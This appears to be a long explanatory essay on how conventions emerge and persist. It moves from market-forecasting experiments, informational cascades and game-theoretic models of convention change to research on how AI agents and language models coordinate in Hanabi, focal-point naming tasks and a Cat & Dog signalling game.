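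In 2005 Cars Hommes and colleagues published an experiment in which they could measure how far a market's price was from the correct one. Six participants, who could not communicate, forecast the price of a share for about fifty rounds and earned more for more accurate forecasts. The share paid an average dividend of 3 per round, and money in the bank earned 5 per cent. The share was worth 60, because 60 in the bank would also earn 3. The participants knew both figures and could have calculated this value.

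A computer used their forecasts to set the price, because investors will pay more today for a share they expect to be expensive tomorrow. Apart from small random changes and the effect of some programmed traders who always expected 60, the price was the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. If everyone forecast 60, the price would be 60. If everyone kept forecasting 80, it would be about 79. Their forecasts would then be 20 above the share's value but only about 1 above its price. The number game based on Keynes's beauty contest works the same way when its target is a fixed amount plus a fraction of the average guess.

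In some of the ten markets the price moved slowly towards 60, and in others it swung above and below that level. In every market the participants came to forecast in much the same way. Hommes and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2008 without the programmed traders and with a much higher limit on forecasts. Prices in most of those markets rose to many times the value of the share.

Peter Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues compared two kinds of market in 2009. One worked like a share market, in which high forecasts raise the price. The other worked like a crop market, in which farmers who expect a high price grow more and so lower it. The equilibrium price was 60 in both. If everyone forecast 70, the price would be about 69.5 in the share market and 50.5 in the crop market. Forecasters in the crop market would miss by almost 20, so they had a strong reason to change their forecasts, and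 prices soon settled near 60. Forecasters in the share market agreed with one another sooner, but often on a price other than 60.

These experiments support Keynes's claim that investors can agree without being right. They also show that agreement is more likely to be accurate when a shared mistake has visible consequences. They do not reproduce the uncertainty Keynes had in mind, because the participants could have calculated what the share was worth. That uncertainty is hard to create in an experiment, because the experimenter needs to know the right price to measure how wrong the market is.

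### How a crowd settles on a mistake

People can copy one another into a mistake even when nobody gains from agreeing. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how in their 1992 theory of informational cascades. Suppose diners choose one at a time between two restaurants, A and B, and A is better. Each diner has had a private tip about which is better, and each tip has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Diners can see where earlier diners went, but they don't know those diners' tips or whether they enjoyed their meals.

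The first diner follows her tip. The second can infer her tip from where she went. If his own tip agrees, he goes there too. If it disagrees, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Both diners choose A 48 per cent of the time. In 36 per cent of cases both tips favour A, and in another 12 per cent only the first diner's tip does, but the coin sends the second diner there too. By the same reasoning, both choose B 28 per cent of the time. They go to different restaurants the remaining 24 per cent of the time.

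Suppose the third diner sees two people in one restaurant but has a tip for the other. The chance that the first two are right and her tip is wrong is 0.48 × 0.4, or 19.2 per cent, and the chance of the reverse is 0.28 × 0.6, or 16.8 per cent. She should therefore follow them, although she can be only about 53 per cent sure that they are right. Since she would have joined them whatever her tip was, the fourth diner learns nothing new from her choice. He and everyone after him face the same decision she did.

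If the first two diners split up, their choices cancel out and the third diner is in the same position as the first. This repeats with each new pair until both diners in a pair choose the same restaurant. The crowd therefore ends up at A with probability 48/(48 + 28), or about 63 per cent, however many people arrive.

The diners would do better to vote according to their tips before anyone ate. A majority vote among three diners would be right 65 per cent of the time, and among 101 diners about 98 per cent. Without a vote, the diners have just as many tips, but most of the tips never affect anyone's choice.

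A cascade is also fragile, like the conventional judgments Keynes described. A newcomer whose tip is right 70 per cent of the time should trust it over a crowd of a thousand if she realises that nearly all of them were copying.

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt reported in 1997 that cascades also formed in a laboratory experiment, in 41 of the 56 rounds where one was possible. A cascade need not be a convention, because these diners do not care where anyone else eats. But people who are trying only to learn about the world can still end up with a shared practice that contains very little knowledge of it.

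### Stable rules and Big Players

The economists Butos and Koppl, in *The Varieties of Subjectivism*, propose a way to tell when markets will behave as Keynes described and when as Hayek described. They trace the two men's disagreement to what each meant by knowledge. In their reading, Keynes thought of knowledge as true belief that a person can justify, so he saw little basis for expectations about the distant future. Hayek thought of it mainly as habits of action, which can be useful to a trader who can't justify them.

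Keynes accepted that experience corrects some expectations, and Butos and Koppl point to his distinction between short-term and long-term ones. A manufacturer who decides how much to produce soon learns what the goods sell for and can adjust. He cannot check a forecast of a new factory's lifetime earnings in the same way, because too much will change before he knows the result.

Hayek thought that competition can improve people's habits even when they don't understand those habits. Butos and Koppl give the example of a trader who picks shares by studying tea leaves. She will probably lose money and leave the market, while traders with better ways of projecting earnings will prosper. Others then have to adopt better methods to keep up. In Hayek's view, competition produces rational behaviour without needing traders to be rational to begin with.

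Butos and Koppl expect this to work well when people compete under stable rules and badly when "Big Players" dominate the market. Big Players are those whose discretionary decisions have a disproportionate effect on everyone else, such as a finance minister who buys and sells the national currency whenever he likes. Traders can then make more money by guessing what he will do next than by studying the economy, and the market starts to resemble the one Keynes described. Butos and Koppl argue that Hayek's theory is the more general one because it can account for both kinds of market.

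Koppl and Leland Yeager tested the idea in 1996 with exchange rates for the Russian rouble in the late nineteenth century. They compared a period when the finance minister, Nikolai Bunge, largely left the market alone with one when his successor, Ivan Vyshnegradsky, intervened actively. They found evidence of herding under Vyshnegradsky, as the theory predicts, but other changes between the two periods could also explain the result.

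Hommes's experiments are a problem for this proposal, because prices strayed from the value of the share even though the rules never changed and all six participants had equal influence. Butos and Koppl could reply that these markets lacked the kind of competition Hayek meant. Nobody went bankrupt, and participants could only make forecasts, so one who knew that the share was worth 60 could not buy it cheaply and collect the dividends. She would have earned less by forecasting 60 while the price stayed near 80.

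Traders in a real stock market can act on such knowledge, but they face the risks that Keynes thought deterred long-term investors. Big Players may make a market less informative, but because of these risks, removing them would not be enough to make it reliable.

### What makes a convention informative

Butos argues that Keynes put too much of the future into a single category. Some uncertain events will happen next week and others in thirty years, and people can choose how far ahead to commit themselves. Someone opening a market stall may have no way to calculate the odds of success, but she will soon know whether anyone is buying and can correct her mistakes.

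Quick results teach people little about the world if they only reflect what other people expect. Hommes's participants saw a new price every round, but they could learn more from it about one another's forecasts than about the value of the share. *Conventions as Shared Cognitive Infrastructures* (2021) describes conventions as habits that people keep because they have worked and that they come to share with those around them. A habit can work because it suits the world or because it pleases other people. An employee who always agrees with a mistaken manager may be rewarded every day without learning anything about the business.

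People also need to try different things. A thousand people who eat at restaurant A could learn that it is good, but not whether restaurant B is better. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of experiments on how culture evolves, notes that selective copying of successful solutions is enough to produce improvement over generations. Selective copying requires people to have tried more than one solution and to know which did better. If they all copy one another before seeing any results, they have only one solution to choose from.

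A practice may also reflect results that are out of date. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people who copy a technique without understanding why it works will struggle to adapt it when their materials or surroundings change. Passing on an explanation can help, but only if the explanation is good enough. Most of the theories that students in Lille passed on left out at least one of the two factors that affected the wheel's speed.

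A convention can therefore contain knowledge of the world as well as expectations about other people, if independent trials have produced results that people could see and act on. Keynes's investors have trouble meeting these conditions. Suppose someone has a rule for predicting whether an investment will do better or worse than average, and the rule is right 60 per cent of the time. She would need about a hundred tests to be fairly confident that it was better than tossing a coin, since coin tosses would give 60 or more correct predictions out of a hundred only about 3 per cent of the time.

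A baker could test a similar rule on her weekly sales in about two years. An investor predicting how railways would perform over thirty years would need three thousand years to run a hundred tests one after another. She could follow a hundred railways at once instead, but the same wars and recessions would affect many of them, so she would learn much less than from a hundred independent tests.

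## How conventions arise, and whether the survivors are good ones

A bad convention can last even when everyone who follows it knows of a better one. A driver who thinks his country chose the wrong side of the road has to keep to it until other drivers change too, whereas a baker who tests a rule on her weekly sales can drop it when it fails. Game theorists and physicists have modeled how conventions form and replace one another, and experimenters have tested parts of these models on people.

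### The naming game

In the naming game, a population has to agree on a name for an object, and any name will do. *A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) sets out the rules. Each member starts with an empty list of names. At each step, two random members meet, one as speaker and the other as listener. The speaker says a random name from her list, or invents one if her list is empty. If the listener already has that name, both cross out every other name on their lists. If he doesn't, he adds it to his.

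Suppose Ann invents "Mira" and says it to Ben, while Cara invents "Sol" and says it to Dev. Ben then says "Mira" to Cara, who now has both names on her list. When Cara next meets Ann, she happens to pick "Mira". Ann knows it, so Cara crosses out "Sol". Now only Dev still uses "Sol", although nobody has tried to get all four of them to agree.

In a population of 2,000, the members invent about 1,000 names. At first their lists of names grow and most meetings fail. Once the lists overlap enough for meetings to succeed more often, each success removes names from the lists, and a single name takes over quite suddenly.

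If anyone can meet anyone, the number of meetings needed to reach agreement grows as the population size to the power of 1.5. A population four times as large needs eight times as many meetings, or twice as many per member. Agreement takes much longer if the members stand in a line and meet only their neighbours. A population four times as large then needs about 64 times as many meetings, because each stretch of the line soon settles on its own name and the borders between stretches move slowly.

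### Strangers who agreed on a name

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, ran a version of this game with people recruited online. Two players saw a photograph of a face, and each had 20 seconds to type a name for it. They each earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, although nobody's balance could fall below zero. They then saw each other's answers and moved on to new partners. Players didn't know the size of the group, and they earned nothing extra if the whole group agreed.

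The groups had 12, 24, 48 or 96 players. In some groups, each player could meet only her four nearest neighbors on a ring. In others, each player could meet only four people chosen at random from the group, and in the rest, anyone could meet anyone.

One name took over in every group where any player could be paired with any other. In the groups of 24, everyone was using it by about round 22. The single group of 96 took about as long, even though most of its players never met one another. But in the larger groups where players had only four possible partners, no name reached more than 45 per cent of players. Some players on rings were matching half the time by the fourth round, but this early success kept the group from settling on one name. Clusters of players who agreed with their neighbours had little reason to change, so several names survived.

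Centola and Baronchelli repeated the test with a fixed list of ten names, shown to each player in a different order, because players might have agreed more easily if they had all thought of the same popular names. The results were the same. An agent in the naming game model could have made 95 per cent of the players' choices. Players seemed to rely more on their latest success than on their whole record.

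The games lasted only 25 to 40 rounds, and the model predicts that groups with scattered partners would have agreed eventually. The experiment still shows that a convention can arise without a leader, a vote or any wish for general agreement. It can't show whether good conventions beat bad ones, because every name was worth the same.

### Adaptive play

The economist Peyton Young studied what happens when one convention is better than another. In his model, from *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993), many different people play the same game over time. Each player looks at a sample of what others did in the past and chooses the best reply to it. Occasionally someone makes a mistake or experiments, and Young treats both as errors. The players need no common knowledge and very little rationality.

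Suppose people exchange documents, and each uses either program A or program B. Program A is better if both people in an exchange have it, but only B can open files made with the other program.

| | Other person uses A | Other person uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **You use A** | 10 | 0 |
| **You use B** | 6 | 7 |

The numbers are your own payoffs. Everyone using A and everyone using B are both equilibria, because a person who switched alone would drop from 10 to 6 if the others used A, and from 7 to 0 if they used B. Everyone would prefer the equilibrium in which they all use A.

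If a share *p* of other people use A, you can expect 10*p* from using A and 6*p* + 7(1 − *p*) = 7 − *p* from using B. A is therefore better only if *p* is more than 7/11, or about 64 per cent.

Suppose each person looks at ten past choices. When everyone uses B, seven people have to choose A in error before someone who sees all seven will choose A on purpose. When everyone uses A, four errors are enough, because a sample of six As and four Bs is below the 64 per cent that A needs. If errors are rare, four close together are much more likely than seven. The population will sometimes switch in each direction, but it will leave A far more easily than B, so it will spend nearly all its time with B, the worse program.

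Young proved a theorem that identifies which convention a population will follow almost all the time when errors are very rare. He calls this convention stochastically stable. In this game it is B, although either convention would last forever if nobody made errors.

Bessis and colleagues mention a similar result by the economists Sanjeev Goyal and Maarten Janssen. An inferior network technology can drive out a superior one if it communicates better with its rival than its rival does with it.

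### Why the safer convention wins

Someone who has no idea what the other person will choose might give each option a 50 per cent chance. Her expected payoff would then be 5 from program A and 6.5 from program B. Game theorists call B risk-dominant because it is the safer choice under this uncertainty.

Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob reached the same result in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (1993). Their players respond to what the whole population is doing now, not to a sample of past play. In a population of 100 where everyone starts with B, a player switches to A only once at least 64 of the other 99 use it. If everyone starts with A, she switches to B once 37 of the others use it. In both models, when a game has two players and two options of this kind, the risk-dominant convention prevails in the long run, even if everyone would be better off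 with the other one.

The better convention can also be the safer one. Suppose that B can't open files made with A either, so that a mismatch gives both people nothing. A person should then use A if more than 7/17 of others do (about 41 per cent). With samples of ten, it takes five errors to move people from B to A and six to move them back. A therefore prevails, even though it is no better than before, because B's users now get nothing when they meet someone who uses A.

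Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, generalized this to games in which people get nothing unless they all make the same choice. In the long run, people playing these games settle on efficient conventions, meaning no alternative would make everyone better off. These conventions also tend to treat the worst-off group relatively well.

In Young's example, a married couple's property can belong to the husband, to the wife, or to both jointly. A sole owner gets 5 and leaves the other with 1, joint owners get 3 each, and a couple who can't agree get nothing. If husbands own everything, a wife will propose joint ownership once she expects more than a quarter of husbands to agree to it. If joint ownership is the custom, a husband will demand everything only once he expects more than three eighths of wives to accept. Joint ownership is therefore harder to dislodge. Young warns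 against taking the example too literally. The example also assumes that neither partner loses more than the other by walking away.

These predictions can also change if the chance of an error depends on how much the person making it would lose, as Ille shows in *State-Dependent Stochastic Stability and the Non-Existence of Conventions*. Dissatisfaction could also matter. Suppose people who use program A try the alternative 1 per cent of the time, while people stuck with B try it 10 per cent of the time. The seven errors needed to leave B then have a chance of one in 10 million, while the four needed to leave A have a chance of one in 100 million, so the better program would last longer. A society that experiments more when things are going badly may therefore avoid getting stuck with the worse program.

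### How long the long run is

The models predict where a population will spend most of its time, but the population may take a long time to get there. Suppose people choose between the two programs one at a time, each looking at the last ten choices, and 5 per cent of choices are errors. A population that uses A will keep it for about 3,000 choices on average, and one that uses B will keep it for about 19 million. If a town makes 100 such choices a day, A will last about a month and B more than 500 years.

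If people look at the last twenty choices instead, it takes eight errors to leave A and thirteen to leave B. Program A would then last about 29 years, and B about 70 million. The prediction that B wins in the end is still correct, but the program the town has now is a much better guide to which one it will have in ten years.

Bessis and colleagues object that in Young's model the long-run outcome doesn't depend on history, which is the assumption Davidson rejected when he said that the past can be a poor guide to the future. They are right about the long run, but if the waiting times are as long as these, history can determine which convention people follow for many generations, even in the model.

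A worse convention can spread much faster when people deal only with their neighbours, as the economist Glenn Ellison showed in 1993. Suppose people stand in a ring, and each exchanges documents only with the two people beside them. If two neighbours both switch to B by mistake, the people on either side of them each have one neighbour using A and one using B. Half is less than the 64 per cent needed to make A the better choice, so they switch too, and B spreads around the ring. Local contact slowed agreement in the naming game because no name was safer than another, but here it helps B spread because B is the safer option.

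Young (1996), in *The Economics of Convention*, applies his theory to which side of the road Europeans drive on. In the model, a convention changes only after errors accumulate by chance, but governments can move everyone at once. Portugal, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1928, and Sweden did so later. If the model predicts a long wait before a convention changes, that prediction therefore applies only if nobody can organise the change.

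### Groups that sank to the worst equilibrium

In 1990 John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published an experiment in which people could see the best equilibrium but failed to reach it. Groups of 14 to 16 students each chose a whole number from 1 to 7. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times the student's own number. Each student therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1, but a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

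Everyone choosing the same number is an equilibrium, whatever the number. In the first round, about 31 per cent of students chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. After each round they learned the lowest number in their group. By the tenth round, about 72 per cent chose 1, and in every group the lowest number was 1.

Trying to avoid a loss was enough to cause this. Suppose a student in a group of 16 thinks each of the others has a 95 per cent chance of choosing 7. The chance that all 15 do is only 46 per cent. Choosing 7 instead of 6 earns her an extra 10 cents if they all choose 7 and costs her 10 cents if they don't, so she should choose 6. The others can reason the same way, and each round gives them more reason to choose a low number. With a single partner, the chance would be 95 per cent, so she should choose 7. When the experimenters had the same two students play together each round,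 most pairs reached 7.

These groups fell to low numbers within a few rounds, far faster than a population that changes only through rare errors. But the game was especially harsh because one cautious person could lower everyone's earnings, whereas a village can still benefit from a custom that one household ignores. Small groups can also pass on their success. In economist Roberto Weber's 2006 experiment, some groups that began as pairs and slowly added members who had seen their record kept choosing high numbers as they grew to twelve.

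### Conventions passed on by advice

The students in Van Huyck's experiment learned from their own results, but most people inherit conventions from someone who followed them before. Andrew Schotter, who had adapted Lewis's definition of convention to institutions, and Barry Sopher studied this kind of inheritance in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games* (2003). Two people played a game once, and then two others took over their roles. If both players chose the first option, one earned 150 and the other 50. If both chose the second, these amounts were reversed. If they chose differently, neither earned anything.

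Each player also received half of what her successor earned, so she had a reason to give good advice. In the main version, successors could read this advice and see the full record of past play. Other versions gave them only the advice or only the record.

Pairs coordinated about 58 per cent of the time with both advice and the record, 49 per cent with advice alone, and 29 per cent with the record alone. Tossing coins would have produced coordination half the time, so pairs with only the record did worse than if they had chosen that way. The players' conflict of interest may explain why. In the equilibrium where each player randomly picks her own preferred option three times out of four, they coordinate only 37.5 per cent of the time.

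Advice helped players more than the record of past play did, even though the adviser had played the game only once and usually knew no more than the record showed. The adviser told a player what to do, and the player could guess that her partner had received advice too. This finding is a problem for models in which people learn conventions only by watching what others have done.

The experiment also shows how an unequal convention can pass from one generation to the next. When a pair followed such a convention, one player earned three times as much as the other. The player who earned less could still sensibly advise her successor to accept it, since refusing alone would leave the successor with nothing. Advice can preserve a convention because the convention helps people coordinate, even if nobody has compared it with an alternative.

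### How many people it takes to change a convention

Some people deliberately try to change a convention, and persist even when it costs them. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on how many such people are needed to change one. Damon Centola and his colleagues recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. The players in each group tried to match one another's names for a face until they had settled on one. The researchers then added confederates, people working for them who always used a different name until the game ended (Centola, *Tipping Point Supplementary Materials*, 2018).

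The confederates made up between about 15 and 35 per cent of a group. They changed the convention whenever they were at least a quarter of the group, but not when they were fewer. In the groups where they succeeded, between 72 and 100 per cent of the members ended up using the new name. A quarter was the critical mass here, meaning the proportion of a population that must persist in a new convention before the rest switch to it.

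A quarter can be enough because people go by only their few most recent partners. Suppose each ordinary player uses whichever name most of her last five partners used. If a quarter of the population is committed to a new name, about 10 per cent of the ordinary players will by chance have met at least three committed people in their last five meetings. These players switch, so about 33 per cent of the population now uses the new name. The remaining players are then more likely to meet people using it, so the share climbs to 40 per cent, then 49, and soon nearly everyone uses it. If only 15 per cent are committed, the spread stalls with about a fifth of the population using the new name.

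The 25 per cent figure depends on the setting. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) applies similar tests to language models and cites thresholds of 10 to 40 per cent in theoretical models. Some field studies suggest 30 to 40 per cent for gender conventions in corporate leadership, while others attribute substantial changes in language and society to minorities as small as 0.3 per cent.

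Whether a minority changes a convention also depends on how long it has. In Centola's experiment, groups that took longer to settle on their first name had less time left after the confederates arrived. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) reports simulations in which committed members move around while ordinary members copy the majority near them. In many of these simulations, the minority always won if it had enough time, and it won sooner when its members moved more. A minority that has not yet changed a convention may therefore just need more time, although real campaigners, unlike simulated ones, can give up.

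The confederates succeeded although their name was no better than the old one. A committed minority could also replace a good convention with a bad one, and in the example of the two programs this would be easier than the reverse. Suppose everyone looks at ten recent choices and a quarter of the population is committed to changing the convention. A person using A switches after seeing at least four Bs, which about 22 per cent of samples will contain, so a minority committed to B would soon succeed. A person using B needs to see at least seven As, which only about 0.35 per cent of samples will contain, so a minority committed to A would make very little progress.

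People can stay with a convention even after most of them have stopped preferring it. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler studied small societies whose members gradually came to prefer a new option. According to Naked Capitalism's *Social tipping points and forecasting norms changes* (2021), everyone knew how preferences were changing, so the old norm could not survive just because people misjudged what others wanted. Societies still easily became trapped in it. The researchers' model correctly predicted the outcome in 96 per cent of societies. It predicted no change in those where about 43 per cent of people had to switch first.

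When participants could set the penalty for not conforming, they set it too high, and the harmful norm lasted. Sanctions like the fines in the ditch-clearing village can protect a useful rule, but also one that nearly everyone would now like to drop.

### When competition between groups could help

In these models and experiments, a convention can last because it is safe, because it came first, or because people advised their successors to follow it, even if it is not the best available. This weakens Hayek's claim that selection favours useful rules, at least where selection happens within a single group. The students whose choices fell to 1 all followed the surviving convention, and each could have earned nearly twice as much under a different one.

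Hayek's claim is stronger for rules like late sowing than for conventions like using Program A. Late sowing helps a farmer whatever her neighbours do, so it can spread one farmer at a time. The first user of Program A gains nothing until enough other people use it too.

Hayek could answer that he was writing about selection between groups. Suppose there are many towns, some using A and others using B. As with the villages and their ditches, a B-town can copy its richer neighbours only if enough of its people change together. Here more than 64 per cent must change, so the town needs something like a public announcement or a law.

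Competition also has to spread the good convention faster than towns lose it. Suppose an A-town keeps its convention for an average of 29 years, as in the example with samples of twenty, and would persuade one town to switch every ten years if it were surrounded by B-towns. Program A would then spread until about two thirds of the towns used it, when A-towns would be reverting to B as fast as B-towns were switching to A. If A lasted only a month, as it did with samples of ten, it would disappear long before another town could copy it.

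Letting people move can help more than copying. The economist Jeffrey Ely showed in 2002 that populations tend to reach the efficient convention if people can choose where to live as well as what to do. A few people who want to use A can move somewhere empty and deal only with one another, without having to persuade a whole town to switch. They get 10 each instead of 7, so others have a reason to follow them.

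However, newcomers have to adopt the local convention when they arrive. If they kept using B and came to make up more than 4/11 of the people residents dealt with, the residents would do better to switch to B too. A town with a good convention therefore has to keep enough contact with other towns for them to learn from it, while making sure that newcomers adopt its convention.

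## What AI agents take over from human conventions

The conventions an AI agent knows when it first meets a stranger depend on its training. Some agents learn only by playing with copies of themselves, so they have to make up every convention they use. A language model learns from a vast amount of human writing, so it starts with many conventions that people already share.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

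Hanabi is a cooperative card game. The cards come in five colours and are numbered from 1 to 5, and the team scores a point for each card it plays in the right order, up to 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own. On her turn, a player can give a hint that points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings, such as "play this card now". Any extra meaning works if both players know it, so these meanings are conventions.

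Researchers usually trained Hanabi agents by self-play, in which a program controls all the players and adjusts its strategy to raise the team's score. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) tested such agents with new partners in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with agents trained by the same method in separate runs. In one pair, the first agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and the second took it to mean "play your second card".

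A simpler game shows why this happens. Two strangers each choose one of ten unlabelled levers. They each earn 1 point if they match on any of nine levers and 0.9 if they match on the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine because it scores more, but a stranger has probably settled on a different one. Two strangers who choose among the nine at random match one time in nine, so they average 0.11 points. They would earn 0.9 by both choosing the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both pick out without having met.

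Other-play leads agents to the tenth lever by changing how they train. An agent still plays with a copy of itself, but in each game the program randomly relabels anything that can be swapped without changing the game. Self-play looks for the strategy *s* with the highest score *J*(*s*, *s*), whereas other-play looks for the one with the highest average *J*(*s*, *φ*(*s*)) over all possible relabellings *φ*. In Hanabi, the program shuffles the colours, so one player's red may be the other's blue, and giving red a secret meaning no longer helps.

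With other-play, the average score between separately trained agents rose from 2.52 to 15.32. It reached 22.07 when the agents also practised predicting which of their cards were safe to play. Hu and colleagues then tested two agents with 20 members of a board game club, who averaged 15.75 points with an other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. Some private conventions survived other-play. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled.

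Other-play accounts for symmetries like the one in the driving game, and by design it ignores the names that Schelling wanted players to use as clues. An agent that has learned only from its own games has no evidence that a stranger will find the same name striking.

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, call coordination with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi an unsolved problem, although the best agents average 24.61 points with partners they know. To make testing cheaper, they trained programs to imitate people, using more than 147,000 games from a website whose players follow a shared set of conventions. Other researchers can test an agent in 1,000 games with these imitators, but they receive only 3,079 of the human games for training, so their agents have to learn human conventions from few examples.

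Other researchers use Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) presents an agent that works out what type of partner it has and adjusts as they play. It cooperated well with people it had never played with, but it can adapt only to partners whose strategies resemble those it has learned. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), an agent that also models its partner did worse in one kitchen layout than an agent trained to play well with a whole population of partners. *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents* (Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to groups of up to five, in which agents have to work with their own team and with strangers at the same time.

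### Models trained on what people have written

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people have written. From this it can learn that Americans drive on the right and that dinner guests thank their hosts, without experience of either. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued that people should think of large models less as intelligent agents and more as a new way of using what other people have learned. They compared the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these turn information scattered among many people into a form that others can use, but lose some of it in the process. For example, the price of tin doesn't show why tin has become scarce, and a model's answer often doesn't show who first made a claim or on what evidence.

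This is close to Hayek's account. Someone who asks a model how to store grain may benefit from the experience of farmers she will never meet, much as the food company's manager benefits from what a mine owner knows. But Hayek thought that people know much that they have never put into words. A model can pick up patterns that writers follow without being able to state them, such as the rules of grammar. It can learn much less about a way of preparing manioc that cooks pass on by demonstration, unless somebody has described it.

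Human writing is also selected differently from the farmers' practices. Villages that sowed too early lost their crops, but a mistaken claim about frost can survive in print as long as people keep copying it, and it may appear far more often than the correction. Developers partly make up for this by training models further on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics. This gives a model something like the farmers' trial and error, so the idea of a cultural technology describes what a model starts with better than what it may learn later.

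In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues proposed that people mostly decide what to do by completing a pattern, which amounts to asking what someone like them does in a situation like this one. For example, a person lowers her voice at a funeral without calculating the consequences of talking loudly. People learn what is appropriate partly from how others react, and it varies with the setting, so a joke that amuses friends may offend a court. Under this theory, people need to learn what others will accept in each setting, but they don't all need to share the same values.

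Language models complete patterns too, so Leibo's theory gives a reason to expect them to pick up norms that nobody has stated, like Hayek's rules. But the theory doesn't require a norm to contain any knowledge of the world, because people can disapprove of harmless behaviour and approve of harmful behaviour. If pregnant women in a town avoid milk and eggs, a model that learned the town's norms perfectly would pick up the taboo, but not the fact that it leaves women undernourished.

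### Trying to give the same answer

A model that has learned what stands out to people should be able to use focal points. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this by asking 301 people in the United States and 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a flower and nine other things. Some people only had to give a valid answer. Others could earn a bonus for matching a randomly chosen partner's answer, or for giving a different one. The models received similar instructions, but no money. The table shows how often two answers agreed.

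| | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two people** | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| **Two copies of the same model** | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| **Two different models** | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Models were better than people at matching, even when paired with a different model. A model chose 1 about 6 per cent of the time when it could name any positive number, but about 79 per cent of the time when it was trying to match, so it was not just repeating a habit.

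Similarity helps copies of a model match, but it hinders them when they need to differ, as when two drivers each prefer the emptier of two roads. Two players who each picked one of 100 cities at random would differ 99 per cent of the time. Two copies of a model may both reason that they should name an obscure city, and then name the same one. Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer as its copy 93 per cent of the time even when the goal was to differ. Models did better when Ballestero and colleagues told them to write a long list of answers and pick one at random, but this only partly solved the problem.

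The same options don't always stand out to models and people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models two sets of multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the aim was to match answers, models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People often chose options that had cultural or personal meaning, while models tended to choose whatever was in the middle. Asking the models for the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to the human level or above.

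More reasoning didn't help. One model, GPT-oss-120B, wrote increasingly elaborate arguments and then sometimes chose the first option on the list, even though the researchers had shuffled the lists.

These tests measured how well models matched one another. To see how models would do with people, Aharon and colleagues used a game in which two players divide disks on a board without talking. Each player says who should get each disk, and both are penalized for any disk they disagree about. The models played against moves that students had made in an earlier experiment. The students averaged about 32 points when paired with GPT-oss-120B, which left few disks in dispute, and about 19 when paired with a smaller version of the model. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how people would respond to a model's play, because the students' moves were already recorded.

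### When no answer stands out

Models can also mistake an arbitrary choice for a shared convention. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested several models in a game called Cat & Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. The pair gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side for free, or spend 5 points to remove the wall. Either player can also end the game and gain a point or less.

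Alice and Bob could earn 10 points every time if they had agreed whether the light means "cat" or "dog", but they have not. Suppose Bob always guesses and interprets her signal correctly with probability *q*. The pair then earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 points on average, which is more than the 5 points from removing the wall only if *q* is above 75 per cent. Between strangers with no convention, *q* is 50 per cent and signalling earns nothing on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

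Many models signalled anyway. As Alice, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light for a cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, took the light to mean a dog. In their written reasoning, one model called its code usual and the other called its code natural. Several other models turned on the light whichever animal they saw, so Bob learned nothing from it. Pairs of different models averaged well below 5 points.

More capable models didn't reliably remove the wall more often. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed it. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed it more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

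Gemini 3 Pro coordinated with copies of itself, as one might expect, since copies should find the same code natural. But when Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, compared with about 75 per cent before. The rest of the time it turned on the light for both animals, as if it and its copy shared a convention, although it had no consistent one.

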